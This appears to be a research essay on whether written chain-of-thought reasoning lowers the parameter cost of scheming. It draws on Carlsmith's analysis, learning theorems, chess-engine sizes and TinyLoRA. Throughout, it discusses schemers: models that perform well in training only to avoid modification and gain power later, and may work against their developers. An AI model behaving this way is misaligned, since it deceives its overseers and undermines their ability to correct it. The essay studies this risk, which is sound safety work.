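Magen and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time method can learn all such neurons without the chains, from inputs and final answers alone. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes they exist, but no one has proved it.

A pseudorandom function is fast to compute with a secret key, but without the key its outputs are practically indistinguishable from coin flips. Cryptographers can construct such functions from any one-way function. A neuron can compute one in polynomially many written steps, with the key stored in its weights. A learning method that could predict new outputs after seeing some examples would distinguish the function from real coin flips, which nobody can predict, and so break the cryptography. If the examples included the complete chains, linear programming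 could find weights that reproduce the computation.

Joshi and colleagues had proved a similar result under the stronger assumption that constant-depth circuits are hard to learn. They needed this assumption because their simulation was efficient only for such circuits, whereas the newer simulation covers any polynomial-time computation.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every neuron of this kind, so learning from answers has to rely on something favorable in the task, the examples or what the model has already learned. The theorem does not identify which practical tasks are hard, and ordinary reasoning problems are not designed to hide a key.

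### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning on final answers has this difficulty too. On a yes-or-no question, the reward provides the same information as the correct answer. But the model writes its own chains, so training can reinforce those that happen to reach the correct answer.

Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed when this succeeds on their task of finding the end of a chain from a given starting point. Each prompt contains two chains of n points. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and receives a reward of 1 if it is the correct end and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the model followed the links in order.

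An untrained model sometimes steps forward, sometimes steps back and sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. After a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries almost no information about its earlier choices. If one step in ten is a jump, at most 59% of walks that start five steps from the end reach it without jumping. For walks that start 100 steps away, the figure is at most 0.003%, so prompts with distant starting points provide almost no training signal.

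Prompts that start near the end do provide a signal, because stepping forward noticeably raises the chance of a reward. The same weights choose every step, so what the model learns there also improves its choices farther away. If a share c of the training prompts start within a fixed distance of the end, the training time needed is at most on the order of

n² / (c · ε²)

for every step to be a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This then holds for starting points the model has never seen. But if no prompts start within some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with n.

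A model can also earn the reward without following the links directly. If it usually steps back and only occasionally steps forward, it will still reach the right end eventually, as long as it almost never switches chains. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that such a model can get nearly the full reward with arbitrarily long chains of thought. Under the conditions of their theorem, training still leads to the direct route.

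The proof covers a one-layer transformer without softmax that starts with a slight preference for stepping forward over stepping back. It assumes that only the attention weights are trained and that no prompts are of intermediate difficulty. In experiments without most of these assumptions, easy examples had the same effect on small models that started from small random weights.

They also tested two language models on systems of arithmetic equations in which one variable depends on others. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the output followed a required format. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. The other had learned only from worked solutions to easier problems of the same type. The table gives accuracy on hard problems, at difficulty 15 for the first model and 20 for the second.

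| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Model trained on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Only problems as hard as the test | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All difficulties up to that of the test | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Only easier problems, up to difficulty 10 or 17 | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Both models did better on hard problems after training on a mixture of easier ones than after training on hard problems alone. Training only on very easy problems did not work either. These failures were less complete than in the theorem, since both models still solved a substantial share of the hard problems.

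The researchers used a language model to classify 100 correct solutions by the trained Qwen model on a version where the relevant equations formed a single chain. In 98 of them, Qwen traced the chain back from the requested variable and then calculated the values in order. Qwen could already write out arithmetic before this training, so the reward may mainly have made it use a familiar method more consistently.

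## Does written reasoning make strategic computation cheap in weights?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith assesses the argument that training favours schemers because it favours simple models. He also points out that a schemer, which does well in training only as a means to a later goal, has to reason in ways that other models don't, and that this reasoning may take up parameters. The theorems about chain of thought seem to imply that it would take up very few if the model can write its reasoning out.

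### Simple goals and extra reasoning

Many different goals can motivate scheming. A model whose long-term goal is to get as much gold as possible has a reason to do well in training, and the same is true if the goal is hydrogen. Far fewer goals lead a model to do well in training directly. If training favours simple goals, it can therefore find a simpler one among those that motivate scheming.

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so a schemer without the concept of honesty would save at most a millionth of the model. But a schemer needs the concept too, because it has to understand what training rewards. The simpler goal can therefore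 save only some of the parameters that make the model pursue one stored concept rather than another. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit the saving is at most 50 parameters. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably have an advantage in simplicity, but a very small one.

The comparison uses AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's assumption that the models differ only in their goals, and have the same knowledge of the world and the same procedure for pursuing a goal. Carlsmith doubts that the procedure would be the same. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to check, probably many times, whether it is time to act on that goal directly. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, which takes more reasoning.

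Let r be the weight bits that this extra reasoning needs, and s the weight bits that the simpler goal saves. A schemer is the simpler model only if r is less than s. Since s may be as low as 50 bits, an r of just 50 bits could be enough to cancel the saving.

### Five premises

The case for a very small r rests on five premises.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The extra reasoning is a computation of many steps | Assumed |
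| 2. Its procedure has a short program | Assumed, and doubtful for some kinds of reasoning |
| 3. Fixed weights can run any short program if the model writes out the steps | Proved for idealised transformers |
| 4. A capable model already stores general reasoning machinery and the relevant facts | Empirical |
| 5. Training favours models that need fewer weight bits | Assumed, with some indirect evidence |

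If all five hold, a schemer needs few extra weight bits, however long it reasons. The theorems support only the third. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, for example, the same weights work for runs of any length. No theorem about transformers can establish that a particular kind of reasoning has a short program, or show what trained models contain or which models training prefers.

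The first premise also limits how much the third can contribute. According to Carlsmith, people who worry most about schemers tend to think the decision to do well in training is easy, because the model only has to notice that it will achieve more if it avoids modification and gains power later, and that doing well in training is the way to do this. He allows ten steps for this in a rough calculation.

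A single forward pass can do ten steps of reasoning without a chain of thought. Four-layer transformers, for example, have learned to compose about 30 permutations without writing anything down. However, a network that does the steps in successive layers may need a copy of the same circuit in each layer. The theorems matter more for long computations, such as comparing many plans several moves ahead.

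### A game tree worked by hand

Backward induction is the textbook method for choosing actions by their later consequences. It starts from the possible outcomes and works back to the first move. Suppose you choose left or right, an opponent then chooses left or right, and you choose once more. Each of the eight outcomes gives you between 1 and 8 points, and the opponent wants you to get as few as possible.

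| Your first move | Opponent's reply | Outcomes still open | Your best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 8 or 1 | 8 |
| Left | Right | 2 or 5 | 5 |
| Right | Left | 3 or 7 | 7 |
| Right | Right | 4 or 6 | 6 |

If you start left, the opponent replies right and you get 5 points. If you start right, the opponent's best reply leaves you with 6. So starting right is better, even though the 8 is on the left.

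A model that works this out in writing produces seven results: your best outcome in each of the four rows, then the smaller number in each pair of rows, and finally the larger of those two. It only needs a rule for finding the larger or smaller of two numbers. As a plain table, that rule has 2 × 64 entries of 3 bits each, or 384 bits. The same table works for a game of any length.

| Moves in the game | Rule table | Results written | Values of the outcomes |
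|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 384 bits | 7 | 24 bits |
| 10 | 384 bits | 1,023 | 3,072 bits |
| 20 | 384 bits | 1,048,575 | 3,145,728 bits |

The rule table stays the same size as the written reasoning gets longer, in line with the third premise. But the model also needs the values of the outcomes, and writing out the steps doesn't reduce the information needed to specify them. In noughts and crosses, a short program can compute these values because the rules determine who has won. In a negotiation, they depend on what the other side wants, what it knows and how it usually behaves, and that information has to be in the model's weights or in the prompt.

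The same division is visible in code. For any game where one player's gain is the other's loss, this line of Python performs the whole backward induction:

`v=lambda p:s(p)if e(p)else max(-v(q)for q in m(p))`

Here p is a position, m(p) lists the positions reachable from p in one move, e(p) is true if the game is over, and s(p) is the final score of the player whose turn it is. The line has 50 characters, or 400 bits. Those bits don't include anything specific to a particular game, which is all in m, e and s.

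### Chess in a few hundred bytes

Chess is a good test of the second premise because its rules are short but playing it well is hard. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules take a few hundred bytes. They note that a short program for backward induction would play perfectly given enough time.

Hobby programmers have competed for decades to fit a chess program into as little memory as possible. The figures in the first three rows of the table come from *Lean Introduction*, a web page on the history of the contest. The fourth row comes from *Toledo Atomchess Game*, Óscar Toledo's page about his own program, and the fifth from ChessBase's *The world's smallest chess engines*.

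| Program | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1K ZX Chess | 672 bytes | 5,376 |
| BootChess | 468 bytes | 3,744 |
| ChesSkelet | 352 bytes | 2,816 |
| Toledo Atomchess | 326 bytes | 2,608 |
| Toledo Nanochess | 1,251 bytes | 10,008 |
| AlphaZero's network | Tens of millions of parameters | More than 160 million |

The smallest programs are incomplete. BootChess cannot castle or capture en passant, and Toledo complains that it makes illegal moves and doesn't search ahead. When ChessBase published its article, only two programs under two kilobytes implemented every rule. Two kilobytes is about 16,000 bits, which is still very little for both the rules and a procedure for choosing moves.

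None of these programs plays well. OSSBlog's *Chess in a Few Bytes* describes the ones it reviews as no match for a good engine. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 27,000 possible sequences to consider when looking three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and about 590 trillion when looking ten moves ahead. A program can skip sequences that cannot affect its choice, which in the best case reduces the 590 trillion to about 50 million. That best case requires always examining the strongest moves first, so the program must already be able to judge which moves are strong.

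No program can search chess to the end from the opening position, so each has to stop somewhere and estimate who is ahead. A tiny program can do this by counting pieces. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program from 2018, uses a neural network to estimate who will win and which moves deserve attention. Even a network with only 10 million parameters at 16 bits each would take 160 million bits, about 60,000 times as many as Atomchess. AlphaZero still searches ahead, and its network supplies the estimates that a short search procedure lacks.

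The second premise therefore holds for the search procedure but not for good play in a reasonable time. Strategic reasoning about people and institutions probably needs more stored knowledge than chess, because nobody can write down its rules in a few hundred bytes.

### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, and its training algorithm is a short program. In principle, a few kilobytes containing the rules, the algorithm and the random seed are enough to describe the entire network. But anyone who wanted to use this description would first have to repeat thousands of hours of training on specialised chips.

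Ordinary description length doesn't count the time a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called "epiplexity" that does. They apply the minimum description length principle to a set of data, but consider only programs that run within a time limit. The length of the best such program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can learn from it. With unlimited time, the best chess strategy has a very short description. With a realistic limit, the description must include the kind of information that AlphaZero stores in its network.

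A short program for strategic reasoning has the same two options. It can work everything out from basic principles, which takes far too long, or use stored judgement, which takes weight bits. A defender of the inference can reply that a capable model needs this judgement for its ordinary work anyway. Writing a business letter or advising on a contract requires understanding people, organisations and plans. Scheming would then be a new use of knowledge the model already has. This reply depends entirely on the fourth premise.

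### What a capable model already stores

The fourth premise is plausible for factual knowledge. Carlsmith notes that every model in his comparison has to understand its training to some extent. In 2023 he asked GPT-4 what Hubinger meant by "deceptive alignment", an older term for scheming, and it gave an accurate definition.

For reasoning machinery, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, provide more direct evidence. They wanted to know how little one has to change in a language model to make it better at mathematics. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small correction to each weight matrix W:

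W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and represent the directions in which it acts most strongly. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many of the network's matrices can share. The correction can therefore do little more than recombine what the model already does.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K with 13 such numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. The paper gives the accuracy before training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the improvement was either 15 points or about three. The results on harder tests are more informative. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

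| Parameters trained | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion. Larger models also needed smaller updates to get the same share of the possible gain, which fits the idea that they already contain more of the mechanisms needed.

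These results come from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. When Morris and colleagues instead trained 13 parameters on worked solutions, accuracy on GSM8K was only 83%. They suggest that a worked solution makes the model learn many irrelevant details, while a reward provides at most one bit per attempt. The model made four attempts at each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems in each of three rounds, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch.

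The experiment supports the fourth premise for mathematics, though Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems. It does not measure how large a weight change a disposition to scheme would need. Language models have been trained extensively to solve problems given in the prompt, but pursuing a distant goal consistently in every kind of conversation may need a larger change.

### A saving that every model gets

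If the fourth premise is true, it may be enough to support the conclusion without the others. A model that can already plan in general needs only a small change to plan for a different goal. This would hold whether it planned in its layers or in writing, so the theorems about chain of thought would add nothing to the argument.

One reply is that a model may have the general ability only when it writes out its steps. The 13 parameters trained by Morris and colleagues improve a skill that a Qwen-2.5 model of this size largely lacks when it has to answer directly. Written steps may well be why a model of this size can have the skill at all.

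But in that case they save weights for every model. Let M be the weight bits for the shared machinery and knowledge, and let g be the weight bits for the goal of a model that doesn't scheme. The two models then need

- M + g without scheming
- M + r + (g − s) with scheming.

The difference is r − s, because M cancels out. Written steps can therefore make M much smaller without making schemers any more likely relative to other models. They make schemers relatively more likely only if they reduce r, the part that other models don't need. They reduce r if the extra reasoning repeats a rule that the network would otherwise have to store in several layers. If the extra reasoning only uses existing machinery in a new way, r was already small, so written steps can't reduce it much.

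### Hidden constants

Existence proofs are a poor basis for estimating r because they leave out constants. The bound for a universal transformer, for example, is the same for every algorithm. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the additive constant in their own theorems becomes negligible only when the data are complex enough. They also warn that imitating a Turing machine step by step can waste a transformer's ability to compute in parallel.

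A constant of a few thousand bits matters a great deal when s is 50, even though it is negligible in a model with trillions of weight bits. The backward induction program takes 400 bits in Python but might take eight in a language with a built-in planning command, and that difference is larger than the whole saving.

A trained model is not an arbitrary language, so the relevant constant is the one for that particular model, given everything it has already learned. That constant could be very small, but one would have to test this on the model itself.

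### Two meanings of simplicity

Carlsmith separates two meanings of simplicity that the debate often mixes: the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python, and the number of parameters the network uses to implement it. As in the shuffle example, written steps can save many parameters but barely shorten the program. If the fifth premise referred to program length, the chain of thought would make almost no difference, so the premise has to refer to parameters.

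Carlsmith also finds the second meaning more convincing. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other purposes, which should help the model earn more reward. On this account, only large differences in parameter use matter. Neither fifty parameters out of a trillion nor the few hundred that extra reasoning might take are likely to affect the reward.

Hubinger, as Carlsmith understands him, imagines that the probability that training produces a model depends directly on the model's simplicity. In a common version of this idea, each additional bit halves the probability. A goal that takes 50 fewer bits is then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times more likely. Seven extra characters of program, at eight bits each, would add 56 bits and more than cancel this advantage.

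A small r is therefore harmless on the first account but can be decisive on the second. Carlsmith mentions experiments in which networks with random weights computed simple functions more often than complicated ones, which is some evidence for a built-in bias toward simplicity. But he did not examine the experiments closely, and such a tendency doesn't show that each bit halves the probability.

### Whether executed steps use up parameters

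A comment under Carlsmith's online summary reaches the opposite conclusion about parameters. Every computation a network performs needs circuits, and circuits restrict the values some weights can have. A model that just does the task needs only the circuits for the task. A schemer also needs circuits for having a goal and for working out that success in training serves that goal. So although a schemer could have many possible goals, fewer settings of the weights may produce a schemer than a model that just does the task.

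The commenter adds that this effect should be strongest for long serial computations. If each step of a four-step circuit must come in a later layer than the one before, there are 210 ways to place the steps in a ten-layer network. If the circuit instead consists of two separate halves with two steps each, each half can be placed in 45 ways, which gives 45 × 45 = 2,025 ways to place the whole circuit. If training tends to find solutions that many settings of the weights can implement, it will find shallow, parallel solutions more often than deep, serial ones.

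This is a good objection to long reasoning within a single pass, but written steps avoid most of it. In the game with 20 moves, the model applies its rule table about a million times, yet the table constrains the weights only once. The number of parameters needed depends on how many different rules there are, not on how often the model applies them. The commenter accepts that a short program can count as simple despite a long running time if one measures simplicity by program length. With a chain of thought, parameter count is also largely independent of running time.

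Part of the objection remains. The weights still have to contain any new rules that scheming requires and something that triggers them at the right time. The model also has to apply the rules almost without error over a long chain, and fewer settings of the weights make it that reliable.

Hubinger's side of the debate can also reply that a model that works out what training rewards may not have to store a detailed specification of it. The extra reasoning would then replace other weight bits, just as backward induction replaces a stored plan that has a separate entry for every position. Whether this saves any bits depends on how long the specification is, and a model that has to understand its training anyway may already have most of that specification.

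### The cost in running time

Even if written steps reduce the number of weights a model needs, they take time to produce. Carlsmith treats this extra time as a separate argument against schemers and makes a rough comparison. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. If the decision to do well in training takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A schemer's simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, even on the generous estimate of a million parameters per concept. Carlsmith therefore thinks the extra time probably outweighs the saving in parameters.

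He warns that the calculation may not apply to models with memory, and a chain of thought is a form of memory. A model can write its conclusion once and read it in every later pass. Reasoning that takes 50 tokens makes up 1% of a 5,000-token chain, but only 0.1% of a 50,000-token chain if the model doesn't have to repeat it. Searching through many plans can take many more tokens, as the million results for the 20-move game show.

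A model can also save time by storing in its weights the conclusion that it should do well in training, instead of working it out each time. The stored conclusion takes up parameters, perhaps as many as a more complicated goal would. Carlsmith adds that training might keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

Stored habits have another advantage over reasoning from a distant goal. Carlsmith compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he enjoys it and the other because he will eventually get paid. Carlsmith expects the first to be better at it because he has developed many small preferences and rules of thumb about bricks. AlphaZero's network plays a role in chess similar to that of these preferences and rules. Carlsmith considers the comparison speculative, but it suggests that training may produce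 stored judgement rather than long reasoning, even when both lead to the same answer.

How much this matters depends on how strictly training selects for small reductions in computation and parameters. Carlsmith thinks other factors, such as how much room developers give a model to write or when they stop training, could easily outweigh differences of 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in parameters. He also reports Hubinger's view that larger models favour simpler algorithms because they have more computation to run them. Longer chains of thought should have a similar effect, because they make short programs with long running times more practical.

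### Whether training finds the short program

A program that needs few weight bits does not help if training never finds it. Several of the small models that learned addition, parity and multiplication of permutations ended up far from the simplest solution. Finzi and colleagues tested more directly whether writing out steps leads a model to a shorter program.

Their task used a row of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three values have eight combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The models saw the first row and had to predict the row 64 steps later. Some predicted it directly, while others were also trained on intermediate rows and wrote those first. The researchers used the course of training to estimate how much information each model had stored.

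Models that answered directly did better with little computation. They probably learned to recognise shapes that move along the row and to predict their collisions, and they stored more such patterns as the researchers increased the computation. Above a threshold, models that wrote 16 rows, one for every four steps, suddenly became better. The amount of stored information then dropped sharply, probably because these models had learned the rule itself and applied it. Writing only two, four or eight rows brought no advantage.

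The inference held in this small case, where written steps allowed a short rule to replace a large collection of learned patterns. But it held only with enough computation, closely spaced steps and an eight-bit rule. Finzi and colleagues consider such cases uncommon. With natural data, they expect models with more computation to discover more structure worth storing.

The training data also included the intermediate rows. Nobody gives a model similar worked examples of its own scheming, and learning a procedure from final answers alone is much harder. But people have written a great deal about plans, motives and deception, and a language model learns from those texts. Strategic reasoning may therefore start from imitation instead of a search for short programs, so the fourth premise is again the important one.

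Carlsmith raises a related doubt about the simplicity argument as a whole. If training found the simplest model that performs well, a schemer's goal would be the simplest one possible, even if it had nothing to do with training. A model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with a goal about hydrogen. He finds this implausible, partly because he expects the path training takes to affect which model it produces.

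### How many bits the argument supports

One way to estimate r is to count the bits in a prompt instruction. Suppose 100 tokens are enough to make a capable model reason in the required way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so the instruction takes about 1,700 bits. A network could also store the instruction as 100 trainable vectors placed before every input. At 4,000 numbers per vector, this takes 400,000 parameters, nearly all of them redundant. The correction by Morris and colleagues takes 208 bits, but it improves performance in mathematics.

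These figures range from 208 bits to 6.4 million bits, at 16 bits per parameter, and none of them measures r. The estimates of s range from 50 parameters to a million. The unit even determines which range has the smaller minimum. Thirteen parameters are fewer than 50, but they take 208 bits at 16 bits each, while Carlsmith counts one bit per parameter, so the 50 parameters take only 50 bits.

The five premises therefore support only the conclusion that r does not have to grow in proportion to the number of steps if a model already has the machinery and the knowledge, and its reasoning applies the same rules repeatedly. They don't give a value for r or establish that r is smaller than s.
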